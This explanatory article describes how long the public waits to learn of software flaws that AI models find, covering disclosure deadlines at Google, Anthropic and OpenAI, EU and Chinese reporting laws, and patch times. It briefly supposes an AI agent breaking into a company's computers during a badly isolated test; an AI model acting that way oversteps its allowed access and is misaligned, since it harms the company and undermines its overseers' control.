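# How long does the public wait to learn what AI systems have found or broken into?

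## What has to happen before the public learns that an AI found a flaw?

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that lets someone do what the program's owner never meant to allow, such as reading private files or taking over the machine. People have searched for these flaws for decades, some to fix them and some to break in, and AI systems now find them in bulk. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an Anthropic update dated 22 May, reported that the company and about 50 partner organisations had used its Claude Mythos Preview model to find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The update described very few of them individually.

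Security people would call each of these an offensive result. The term also covers an AI system building an attack or breaking into a computer, whether or not anyone intended it. The public tends to hear of offensive results late. Much of the delay comes from customs the security trade developed for people who find flaws, long before AI systems began finding them.

### The vocabulary

The usual reference for known flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalogue. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. An exploit is the working code, or the sequence of steps, that uses the weakness to gain unauthorised access or control. Google Project Zero (2019), the disclosure policy page of Google's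 vulnerability research team, says an attacker would usually need to do substantial further development to turn one of the team's reports into a practical attack.

CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, lists three meanings of "zero-day vulnerability". The US government uses the term for a flaw that neither the vendor nor the public knows about. Others use it for a flaw that becomes public before the vendor has heard of it, or before a fix exists. The definition matters when a company announces that its AI has found zero-days. If the company reports a flaw privately, the flaw fits the government's definition until the report reaches the vendor. If a fix then comes out before the flaw becomes public, the flaw never fits the other two definitions.

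An advisory is a public notice of a flaw. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the NSA and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, recommends that an advisory describe the flaw and its root cause, name the affected versions, help customers judge the risk, tell them what to do and report whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw. The recommended contents do not include an exploit. Most advisories carry a CVE identifier, which points to a record in the CVE catalogue. People may cite the identifier while its record is still empty, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* calls "Reserved but Public". A record only has to name a product, describe the flaw and its type, and link to one public source, and the issuer can add the type later if it cannot yet determine it.

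CVE records cover flaws in products. When an AI system breaks into a company's computers, there may be no CVE record, because the CVE Program advises against assigning CVE numbers to flaws in software that was never publicly available. Whether the public learns of the break-in depends on whether the AI system's owner or the company chooses to disclose it.

### Why finders tell the maker first

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after a fix or an agreed deadline. The maker hears first because it can repair the flaw; CISA describes the producer of the software as usually the best placed to deal with it. The период of silence before publication, called the embargo, is meant to give the maker time to write and test a fix and users time to install it, since attackers can start using published details at once. CISA's *Binding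 Operational Directive 20-01*, which makes US civilian agencies publish a policy for outside reporters, gives the same reason. CERT/CC's *Why Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures?* describes the practice as a middle course between publishing everything immediately and never publishing anything, and cites earlier Carnegie Mellon research that neither extreme is best for society. The deadline keeps the private phase from dragging on. According to Google Project Zero, Google's researchers spent over a decade letting vendors set the date, and many fixes took more than six months while some flaws were never fixed.

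Advocates of immediate publication, or "full disclosure", argue that attackers may already know about a flaw. If someone is already exploiting it, publication lets users protect themselves right away and presses the vendor to hurry, as Evans, Grosse and colleagues (2010) explain in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*. AI adds a second reason to publish. If one researcher with a model can find a flaw, another with the same model probably can too, and then an embargo mostly keeps the news from defenders. Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, proposed treating any security bug an AI finds as public, in a message that Tarreau (2026) quoted and answered on 6 May in *Documentation*. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* quotes him calling such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret". The kernel's own documentation now tells people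 to treat AI-assisted reports as public. According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, this is because several researchers tend to make the same finding at the same time. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, pointed to maintainers of widely used internet name-server software who seem to be moving the same way.

Whether a flaw should be kept private at first depends on whether an attacker already knows about it, and the finder can rarely tell. CISA and its partners acknowledge that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the flaw themselves, but they still recommend giving the maker time to develop and test a fix. Outside projects like the Linux kernel, the industry's convention is still to report a flaw privately to the maker and set a deadline for disclosing it, so flaws found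 by AI are normally kept private at first.

### One flaw, day by day

CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* breaks the process into six phases, adapted from an international standard: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. To illustrate how many days each phase might take, suppose an AI model examines an open-source library that web browsers use to display pictures, and finds that a malformed picture makes the library write outside its own memory.

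| Day | What happens | Days since the previous step | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model flags the flaw and builds an exploit on a test machine | – | Nothing |
| 14 | After triage, the finder sends a private report to the maintainer | 14 | Nothing |
| 40 | The maintainer releases a fixed version | 26 | Some changed lines of code |
| 42 | The maintainer publishes an advisory and a CVE record | 2 | The product, the versions, the type of flaw, its severity |
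| 85 | The finder publishes the full analysis and the exploit | 43 | Enough to repeat the result |
| 200 | Most users have installed the fixed version | 115 | Nothing new |

On day 0 the flaw is only a candidate finding, because models also report flaws that do not exist. To confirm that a flaw is real, Anthropic says, someone reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report. The maintainer, often a volunteer, then repeats part of this work before starting on the repair. Some maintainers ask to receive bugs without this triage, and by late May Anthropic had sent them 1,129 without further assessment. This shortens the wait before the report but lengthens the maintainer's queue.

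The fixed version on day 40 already reveals something about the flaw. Google Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to disclosure, even when nobody has labelled it a security change, because attackers study patches to work out what was wrong. The patch helps a skilled attacker who is watching this library, but it does little for someone trying to learn what AI systems can do, who has no reason to look at those lines.

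The publication lag is the time from the AI system's offensive result to the release of enough detail for an outsider to check it. For the invented flaw, the waits up to full details add up to 14 + 26 + 2 + 43 = 85 days. The last wait is the longest because the finder holds back the analysis for 45 days after the fix to give users time to update. The time users take to install the fix, called the patch gap, is not itself part of the sum. If the maintainer had never produced a fix, the wait would have ended at the finder's deadline, which depends on whose policy applied.

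### Four things that can become public

The public waits 85 days to learn what the flaw is. The public can also learn that a model has a certain capability, that a particular flaw exists, and that an AI found it, each on a separate schedule.

A developer can announce what its model can do before it discloses the flaws the model found. Suppose the developer of the invented model announces on day 30 that it has found hundreds of serious flaws in open-source software. The total includes the picture library's flaw, but outsiders can't tell. Anthropic took this approach in May, when it published aggregate statistics and a few examples but withheld the details of its partners' findings to protect users. Readers have to take the developer's word for such a claim unless the developer has also published something like a hash commitment, a digital fingerprint of the secret report that outsiders can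 later compare with the report itself.

The public first learns of the flaw on day 42, when the advisory is published. Its existence could have been announced sooner with little harm to anyone. In a trial that began in 2025, Google Project Zero committed to disclosing the existence of each report within a week of filing it, which here would mean day 21 at the latest. The team reasons that all complex software contains vulnerabilities, so merely knowing that another one exists does not materially help an attacker. If a vendor instead fixes a flaw silently, leaving it out of the release notes, outsiders may never learn that it existed. Even the finder may have to search for the fix. Anthropic says it uses Claude to scan for fixes released without an advisory.

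The AI's role in finding the flaw is the easiest of the four facts to lose. CVE Program rules forbid crediting people, organisations or tools in a record's description, and the separate credits field is optional. The advisory may thank a researcher without mentioning the model they used. In the invented case, the finder discloses the model's role on day 85, in their own analysis. Without that analysis, the flaw would have looked like any other in the catalogue.

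For this one flaw, the public waited 30 days to learn of the capability, 42 to learn that the flaw existed, and 85 to learn both its details and that an AI had found it. The AI's role might easily never have been disclosed. A statement that "the lag is six weeks" means little unless it specifies which wait is meant.

In real cases, too, these steps happen at different times, and not always in that order. By 22 May Anthropic had told the public that Mythos Preview had found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and had built an exploit for it. The exploit let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity, and so run a fake bank site that looks genuine. The flaw had a patch and a number, CVE-2026-5194, but the full technical analysis was due "in the coming weeks", so readers could not yet learn from Anthropic's account how the exploit worked.

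### The delay as a problem of evidence

Published flaws reflect what AI systems could do at an earlier time. In the same update, Anthropic calls disclosed vulnerabilities a "lagging indicator" of what its models can do. The company gains if people believe its unpublished results are impressive, so its word alone would be weak evidence, but the lag follows from the embargo, whatever the finder's motives.

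The wait differs from flaw to flaw, so outsiders cannot correct for it by treating the public record as a fixed number of days old. In an invented example, a model finds 100 flaws on 1 March. Full details of 30 come out after 50 days and of another 50 after 100 days, while the last 20 are fixed silently and never made public. An outsider counting public flaws on 1 May gets 30. If an older model found 50 flaws the year before and 40 of them are public by then, the older model looks better, although it found half as many. By 1 July the new model's count is 80, and it ranks first.

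The flaws published late may also differ in kind from those published early. Evans and colleagues observed that a design error takes longer to fix than a simple memory error. In an extreme case, Google Project Zero extended its usual 90 days to 216 for Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in the design of computer processors. If AI systems are finding deep flaws like these, outsiders should expect to see them last, and a new model's published record will lean towards flaws that were quick to repair.

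Announced totals have the opposite weakness, because they can be published before the flaws have been checked. Mythos Preview estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it had found in open-source projects were of high or critical severity. When Anthropic published that number in May, human assessors, most of them at independent security firms, had examined 1,752. They found that 1,587 were real and confirmed the high or critical rating for 1,094, or 62.4 per cent. If the same share of the remaining candidates is confirmed, the total will be about 3,900, and the published number will have overstated the count of serious flaws by about 60 per cent.

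## How long may a finding stay secret under disclosure policies?

How long a flaw may stay secret depends mostly on who reports it, because finders write their own disclosure policies. In December 2026, the deadlines for an ordinary flaw without a fix ranged from 45 days to no deadline. In November, two prominent finders had announced they would cut their deadlines to as little as 30 days, and both gave AI as the reason.

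The deadlines count from the day the finder reports the flaw, which may be long after an AI system found it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to notifying maintainers as soon as possible, but also to sending reports no faster than they can absorb them. A flaw that Anthropic has confirmed can therefore go unreported with no deadline running. The policy covers only flaws that Anthropic discovers, so it does not apply to those a partner company finds by running Claude on its own products.

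### Google's move to fixed dates

From 2021 until November 2026, Google's vulnerability research team, Project Zero, gave vendors 90 days to release a fix under its *90+30 policy*. The team published the details 30 days after the fix if the vendor met that deadline, and on day 90 if it did not. A vendor that needed slightly longer could ask for up to 14 more days, and the details then came out on day 120. Willis (2025), writing for the team, said the policy aimed partly to improve patch adoption, but acknowledged that getting fixes onto users' devices was still a significant problem.

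On 13 November 2026 the team dropped the 30 days. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced the "Full 90" policy, under which the team publishes a flaw's details 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The table applies each rule to two flaws, one fixed 47 days after the report and the other after 83 days.

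| Rule | Details of the flaw with a fix on day 47 | Details of the flaw with a fix on day 83 |
|---|---|---|
| 90+30 (2021 to November 2026) | Day 77, 30 days after the fix | Day 113, 30 days after the fix |
| Full 90 (since 13 November 2026) | Day 90, 43 days after the fix | Day 90, 7 days after the fix |
| Full 60 (from 2 February 2027) | Day 60, 13 days after the fix | Day 60, 23 days before the fix |
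| Full 30 (from 3 January 2028) | Day 30, 17 days before the fix | Day 30, 53 days before the fix |

Under the old rule, the team published a flaw 30 days after its fix. Full 90 therefore lengthens the wait for flaws fixed before day 60 and shortens it for those fixed later. A flaw fixed on day 10 used to become public on day 40. It now stays secret until day 90, unless the vendor asks the team to publish sooner.

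This probably affects open-source software most. According to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines as researchers tighten bug disclosure*, Silvanovich wrote on X that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw the team reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, except for one that took 31. Under 90+30, the details of nearly all those flaws would have come out before day 60. Under Full 90, flaws fixed as quickly stay secret for at least a month longer. After more than a year of Full 90, Full 60 will shorten the wait, but details of any flaw fixed before day 30 will still come out later than under 90+30.

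Project Zero had run a similar trial earlier, in which it withheld details for the full 90 days even when the vendor fixed the flaw early, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*.

### Google's reasons

Silvanovich argues that large language models (LLMs), the technology behind systems such as Claude, help attackers find and exploit flaws faster. LLMs have also made it more likely that several parties, some of them malicious, will find the same flaw during an embargo. Attackers can also use an LLM to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. Silvanovich now treats the time between patch and exploit as zero, which she calls a reasonable though imperfect model. If so, withholding the details after a fix hides little from attackers and may give users a false sense of secrecy.

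The team also has too many reports to handle in the old way. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Under 90+30, it had to agree with the vendor on whether each flaw was fixed, often after several exchanges, and then decide whether to grant extra time. A fixed date makes both steps unnecessary. One stated goal of the new policy is to let the team and vendors automate it.

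The argument about patches fits poorly with Full 90, which keeps a flaw fixed on day 47 secret for another 43 days. If attackers can read the patch at once, those 43 days mainly keep the details from everyone else. The wish for a date that needs no negotiation explains this delay better than any benefit from secrecy does, and the delay matters less as the deadline gets shorter.

### Anthropic's deadlines from January 2027

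Anthropic announced its own cuts three days after Google, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For flaws it reports before 1 January 2027, maintainers have 90 days, and the company waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details. For later reports, the deadline is 30 days for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 days for all others, and the wait after a patch is 30 days. The deadline for a critical flaw is therefore 31 March 2027 if Anthropic reports it on 31 December 2026, but 31 January 2027 if it reports it a day later.

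Under the old terms, a maintainer who patched on the last allowed day could keep the full details secret until day 135 (90 + 45). The new limit is day 60 for a serious flaw and day 75 for a less serious one. Full details of the two flaws in the table above would have become public on days 92 and 128 under the old terms. Under the new terms, the deadline would have passed before either flaw was fixed.

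Anthropic does not specify what details it will publish if a deadline passes without a patch. The company aims to "share details publicly with defenders" at the deadline or when a patch comes out, whichever is earlier, but generally holds back "full technical details" until 30 days after a patch. If it releases only a warning and advice on protection at the deadline, the public will learn that the flaw exists, but outsiders will still be unable to check what Claude did.

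Like Google, Anthropic cites rediscovery, which it says is becoming more common. It also says that older policies assumed fixes would be written at human speed, whereas models can now help write them. The new deadlines do not cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. This free service scans the code of open-source projects whose maintainers apply, and sends the results directly to those maintainers. As automated scanning spreads, more of what AI systems find may be reported this way.

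### OpenAI's open-ended policy

OpenAI sets no deadline. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025) describes the company's timelines as "open-ended by default" and calls this a developer-friendly choice. OpenAI expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly and need closer work with maintainers. Google and Anthropic considered the same growth in what models can find but reached the opposite conclusion, largely because they gave more weight to attackers using similar models.

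OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (version dated 22 September 2025) sets no deadline for publishing a flaw. The company normally publishes only when the vendor or maintainer agrees. It may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, if the recipient cannot be reached or has not acted diligently, if the law requires publication, or if it judges publication essential to protect users or the public interest. These grounds are broad enough to let OpenAI publish almost any neglected flaw, but none of them obliges it to. A vendor that works steadily on a fix but never consents could keep a flaw secret indefinitely, and outsiders cannot tell when publication is overdue.

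### Deadlines elsewhere in the security trade

The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company TrendAI, buys flaws from independent researchers and reports them to vendors. Its *Disclosure Policy* gives a vendor 120 days to fix a flaw. If the vendor then has no fix and no reasonable explanation, the programme publishes a limited advisory that includes ways to reduce the risk. If the vendor never answers, the programme can publish an advisory 15 business days after first contact. As soon as the vendor hears of a flaw, TrendAI's customers may receive filters that block attacks on it, so they can be protected months before the public learns of the flaw.

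VulnCheck, another security company, also sets a 120-day limit in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* but treats any published patch as public disclosure. If a patch is published on day 47, VulnCheck considers the flaw public that day, while Google now waits until day 90.

CERT/CC has the shortest standard deadline of these organisations for an unfixed flaw. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may decline to publish some reports, depending on their scope and severity and on whether its involvement would help.

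Linux distributors have a much shorter limit, but it applies to a later stage. A distribution, such as Debian, is a packaged version of an operating system, and its makers need to prepare updates when someone fixes a shared component. They learn of upcoming fixes on private mailing lists. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* caps the embargo on these lists at 14 days and recommends less than seven. For a Linux kernel flaw, the reporter must first tell the kernel's security team and wait for a fix, so the 14 days come on top of the repair time. A flaw generally counts as public under the list policy if its fix is already visible in a public code repository.

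When the embargo ends, the reporter must post enough detail for people outside the list to fix the flaw. The reporter can post an exploit one to 30 days later. Openwall gives a median embargo of 6.7 days for 139 reports between January and October 2026. The longest embargo, almost 58 days, was for a report labelled "AI slop" in the eventual public posting.

### Whether severity should set the deadline

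Anthropic gives maintainers less time for serious flaws, while Google sets the same deadline for all flaws, a difference Infosecurity Magazine also noted. Silvanovich accepts that a vendor may reasonably leave a minor flaw unfixed for a while, but she argues that severity affects how much harm attackers can do with a flaw, not how likely they are to find it.

A simple calculation supports her for a single flaw. Let *p* be the chance that attackers find an unfixed flaw by themselves and use it, *q* the chance that they use it after the finder publishes the details, and *H* the harm if they do. The expected harm is *pH* if the finder keeps the flaw secret and *qH* if the finder publishes it. Because *H* multiplies both, the size of the harm doesn't affect which option is better.

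Maintainers rarely have only one flaw to fix, though. A team with time to repair only one of two flaws this month should start with the one that could do more harm. A shorter deadline for severe flaws encourages that order, which is a good reason for Anthropic's two deadlines. But someone then has to settle each flaw's severity rating. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's assessment when they disagree, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gains 15 days. If Google's team adopted two deadlines, it would have to reopen the negotiations it is trying to end.

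A longer deadline for minor flaws would change few of the disclosure dates for Google's own reports, because the team submits only flaws of substantial severity.

### The dispute over 30 days

Before it settled the schedule, Google's team consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. The vendors worried most that a sudden change would give attackers the details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still learning to repair them faster. They also warned that a harsh deadline would push engineers to fix flaws reported by Google's team ahead of more severe ones reported by others. Some vendors might conclude that they could not meet the deadline and stop trying.

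The team responded by spreading the cuts over almost 14 months. Silvanovich accepts that secrecy still has some short-term benefit, and she hopes vendors will improve until they can fix every reported flaw quickly. The gradual schedule addresses the concern about a sudden change. It does less to address the concern about priorities, because a vendor with a backlog in 2028 will still have a reason to start with whichever flaw is about to become public.

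Critics outside the vendors worried more about the maintainers who have to fix the bugs. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, whom ITPro quotes, predicted that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". Silvanovich replied with her figures on volunteer projects. These are good evidence that small projects can meet a 30-day deadline for Google's reports, which the team holds to high standards of clarity and reproducibility, but weaker evidence about the total load on a maintainer who also receives reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and strangers using chatbots. According to an analysis that ITPro cites, the number of vulnerabilities discovered in 2026 had reached 100,000 by November, more than double the total for all of 2025.

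Defenders of the change reply that attackers are not bound by disclosure deadlines. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told ITPro that the vendors' point about priorities was fair, but that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

There is some older evidence on whether a shorter deadline makes vendors work faster. The Zero Day Initiative once allowed 180 days, and in *New disclosure timelines for bugs from faulty patches* it says the cut to 120 helped reduce the time vendors took. CERT/CC considers 45 days already tough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter deadline would realistically help. The two positions are compatible, because a vendor with 180 days may have time to spare that a vendor with 45 does not. Neither organisation's experience shows what will happen at 30 days with AI helping to write the patches.

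### Extensions, exceptions and flaws under attack

Most policies allow extra time for a vendor that is close to a fix, and several set a much shorter deadline for flaws that attackers are already using.

| Whose policy | Extra time for the vendor | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero, 90+30 | Up to 14 days on request | 7 days to fix it, plus up to 3 |
| Silvanovich, Full 90 and after | None, apart from rare exceptions | Google's company-wide policy, with its 7-day limit |
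| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 14 days if the maintainer is making progress | 7 days, plus up to 7 |
| OpenAI | No deadline to extend | May publish without consent |
| Zero Day Initiative | Only in rare circumstances | No general rule |
| VulnCheck | None | 7 days |
| CERT/CC | Case by case | Usually less than 45 days, with no set number |

A seven-day limit still gives the vendor a chance to produce a patch or some other protection before the flaw becomes public. Under Google's old rule, if the vendor fixed such a flaw within the seven days, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the full details, which meant day 37 at the latest.

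The Zero Day Initiative has separate deadlines for flaws that survive a faulty patch. It allows 30 days for a critical flaw if attacks have begun or are imminent, 60 days for a critical or high-severity flaw if the first patch gives some protection, and 90 days for the rest. TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022) reports that the programme introduced these deadlines because vendors were releasing too many ineffective patches, and that it had been paying researchers repeatedly for effectively the same flaw.

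These policies allow more time for some flaws. Google's team still makes occasional exceptions for cases like the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, and CERT/CC allows longer when the repair means changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. It also reserves the right to wait longer than 30 days after a patch when users need more time to install it.

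Anthropic's 30 days are best read as a target, because the company writes that it "aims" to publish by then and lists several broad reasons to deviate. Google's new rule sets a date based only on when the flaw was reported. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws had already passed its 90-day deadline without publication, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days.

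### Laws that put governments ahead of the public

Disclosure policies are voluntary, but the European Union and China have laws that require companies to report certain flaws to the authorities. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of its other rules. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer that learns someone is exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

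The reports go through a single online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform was live from the day the duty began, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). A national incident response team receives each report and forwards it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, though it may delay this on justified security grounds. The same duty will extend to open-source software stewards in December 2027. Late or missing reports can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*.

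The public is not on the list of recipients, but manufacturers must inform users affected by a flaw and, where appropriate, all users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. A warning that names the product and the remedy would still not let an outsider reproduce the flaw.

Most of what AI systems find in laboratories falls outside this law. Its definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw in a system without the owner's permission. A flaw that Claude finds and a maintainer patches before anyone exploits it does not qualify. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers during a badly isolated test, it is unclear who the malicious actor would be. The separate duty to report severe incidents might apply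 instead. TechTarget describes these as events that compromise sensitive data or run malicious code in a product. The private disclosure policies set dates for publishing flaws but none for telling the public about a break-in.

China's rule, the Administrative Provisions on Security Vulnerabilities of Cyber Products, covers flaws that nobody has exploited yet. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) still list it among the laws in force. When the rule was new, the security company Binary Defense said it required disclosure of zero-day discoveries to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Data from the ministry's database must also be shared with CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

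Binary Defense warned that the ministry might pass flaws to state hacking groups, giving them a head start before publication. According to the Atlantic Council, attackers need a steady supply of new flaws because companies keep patching old ones. The reporting duty gives the ministry an opportunity to supply them, but neither that nor the attackers' need shows that the ministry has handed over any particular flaw.

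## How long do fixes take, and how do release cycles add to the wait?

Most disclosure policies let a finder publish the details of a flaw some weeks after the fix, even if the deadline is far off. The public's wait therefore depends largely on how quickly maintainers fix flaws and release the fixes.

### From private report to release

In the earlier example, the picture library's fix came out 26 days after the private report. The maintainer might spend the first five days getting to the report, reproducing the flaw with the malformed picture and deciding whether an attacker could use it. Finding the cause would take another day, because the crash happens in one part of the code and the mistake, a wrongly calculated picture width, is in another. Writing a fix and checking that ordinary pictures still open would take two days. Backporting the fix, which means adapting it to older versions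 that people still use, would take three more. The work would be finished after 11 days, but the fixed version would come out 15 days later, in the next scheduled release.

Judging a report can take longer than repairing the flaw. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) says assessing each report takes hours to days for curl, the widely used data-transfer tool whose development he leads. Once his team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. Testing takes time too, and skipping it is risky. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on AI in vulnerability research, cites an earlier study in which about 7 per cent of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw.

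Outsiders can rarely see how much of a vendor's fix time goes to writing a patch and how much to releasing it, but open-source browsers publish their patches before shipping them. Schoen (2022), writing for Google's Project Zero, used this to split the fix times of 75 browser flaws into those two stages.

| Browser | Flaws | Average days from report to public patch | Average days from public patch to release |
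|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 | 24.6 |
| WebKit | 27 | 11.6 | 61.1 |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 | 21.1 |
| All | 75 | 8.8 | 37.3 |

About four-fifths of the average wait came after the patch was visible. Some of the time before that was also spent waiting, because Firefox's developers held back security patches to shorten the period in which attackers could study them.

### Waiting for the next release

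When a vendor releases fixes on set dates, part of the wait depends on when in the cycle a fix is ready. If releases come every *T* days and a fix is ready at a random moment, it waits between zero and *T* days, or *T*/2 on average. That is about 15 days for a monthly cycle and 45 for a quarterly one. If the vendor also stops accepting changes a week before each release so it can test them together, the average wait grows by seven days.

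Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of the flaws the team reported in 2026, includes three in Samsung's media software reported on 3 August. Samsung fixed one on 8 September, after 36 days, and another on 6 October, after 64. The third still had no fix on 3 November. The second fix came 28 days after the first, apparently because it missed one release. In Project Zero's list for 2025, most of Samsung's autumn fixes came in batches exactly four weeks apart.

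Microsoft releases most of its fixes once a month, on "Patch Tuesday". Schoen suspects this is why the company averaged 83 days per fix between 2019 and 2021 and needed the 14-day grace period for 15 of 80 flaws. The wait can be shorter when a report arrives soon before a release. Project Zero reported a Windows flaw on 5 October 2026, and Microsoft fixed it eight days later, on that month's Patch Tuesday.

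Release cycles will matter more under the 30-day deadlines that Google and Anthropic have announced. If a repair takes ten days and the vendor releases monthly, the chance that a release falls within the remaining 20 days is 20/30, or about 67 per cent. With quarterly releases it is 20/91, or about 22 per cent. A vendor can avoid the wait by issuing security fixes between its regular releases, as Chrome's developers do.

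### Measured fix times

At the start of 2020, Project Zero said that 97.7 per cent of its reports were fixed within its 90-day policy, according to Security Magazine. Schoen's figures for reports from 2019 to 2021 are somewhat lower. Vendors fixed 346 flaws, 294 of them within 90 days and another 34 during the grace period, about 95 per cent in all. The average fix time fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 52 for those reported in 2021. By vendor, the average was 25 days for Linux, 44 for Google, 69 for Apple and 109 for Oracle, though Oracle's figure rests on seven flaws. Schoen warns that vendors may treat Project Zero's reports as more urgent than other people's, because the team is known for reliable reports and will publish if the vendor misses the deadline.

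Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the high- and critical-severity flaws Claude Mythos Preview found in open-source software took an average of two weeks to fix. Lbath and colleagues found that flaws reported to Chrome by outsiders took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix in 2026. When the report named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. In their sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026.

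These figures cover different software and reporters, but none can include a fix time for a flaw that is still unfixed.

| Source | Flaws with a fix | Time to fix | Flaws left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoen | 346, reported 2019–2021 | 61 days on average | 11 unfixed, 14 that vendors chose not to fix |
| Project Zero | 57, reported in 2026 | 48 days on average | 50 still open on 3 November |
| Anthropic | 75, by 22 May 2026 | Two weeks on average | 455 unpatched |
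| Lbath and colleagues, Zero Day Initiative sample | 1,417 advisories, 2016–2026 | Yearly medians of 96 to 119 days | All unfixed cases |

### What the averages leave out

Suppose a finder reports ten flaws on 1 January. By 1 April, 90 days later, maintainers have fixed six of them, after 10, 12, 14, 20, 24 and 40 days. The average for the fixed flaws is 120/6 = 20 days. The other four have gone unfixed for 90 days each, so the average for all ten must be at least (120 + 4 × 90)/10 = 48 days. If maintainers eventually fix those four after 100, 120, 150 and 190 days, the average for all ten will be 68 days.

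The median is more reliable because, once six of the ten flaws have fixes, it no longer depends on how long the other four take. It is 32 days, halfway between the fifth and sixth fix times of 24 and 40 days.

This makes Anthropic's two-week average hard to interpret, since it mainly describes the quick repairs. Maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, about 14 per cent, so the median fix time for the whole group was unknown. Anthropic had also been sending these reports for only about nine weeks, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), so no patched flaw could have taken longer than that to fix.

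Project Zero's list for 2026 allows a better estimate because it gives the report date of every unfixed flaw. Six had passed their deadline by 3 November, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Adding those six to the fixed flaws, at their age on that day, raises the average from 48 days to 61. The other 44 open flaws are harder to count, since some were only four days old. The Kaplan–Meier method handles this by calculating, at each age, the share of flaws still open that were then fixed, and counting each unfixed flaw only up to its present age. It gives a median of about 70 days for all 107 flaws, compared with 42 for the fixed flaws alone. The estimate is rough, partly because ten of the open flaws are Apple flaws that the team reported on a single day.

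Lbath and colleagues conclude that the time to fix has not changed noticeably since AI systems began finding flaws in large numbers. Their Zero Day Initiative figures support this for flaws that vendors do fix, but would not show a growing backlog of unfixed reports. The most recent quarter had the highest median in the series, 148 days, though it covered only six weeks and 28 flaws. Chrome's fixes for AI-found flaws may look quick partly because of the same bias. If most of these reports are recent, those that take longer to fix are still open and so aren't counted.

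### More reports than maintainers can handle

In August 2026 the team behind OpenSSL, an encryption library, said its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 reports and enquiries a month, up from about nine, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If each message took one working day to assess, the monthly work would grow from less than half of one person's time to more than three people's, not counting the time needed for fixes.

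Bad reports were the main complaint in 2025. Stenberg's team stopped paying cash rewards for flaws in curl early in 2026, after receiving a large number of invented ones. He says the reports are now good, but they keep growing in number and many are duplicates, because people run the same tools on the same code. *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (Help Net Security, 2026) says Linus Torvalds described the Linux kernel's security list as "almost entirely unmanageable" for the same reason. It also quotes the researcher Shubham Shah, who says organisations now take far longer to review legitimate reports.

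Part of the trouble is that checking a possible flaw costs far more than finding it. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, checking them would take 1,780 hours, close to a year's work for one person, and cost $128,000.

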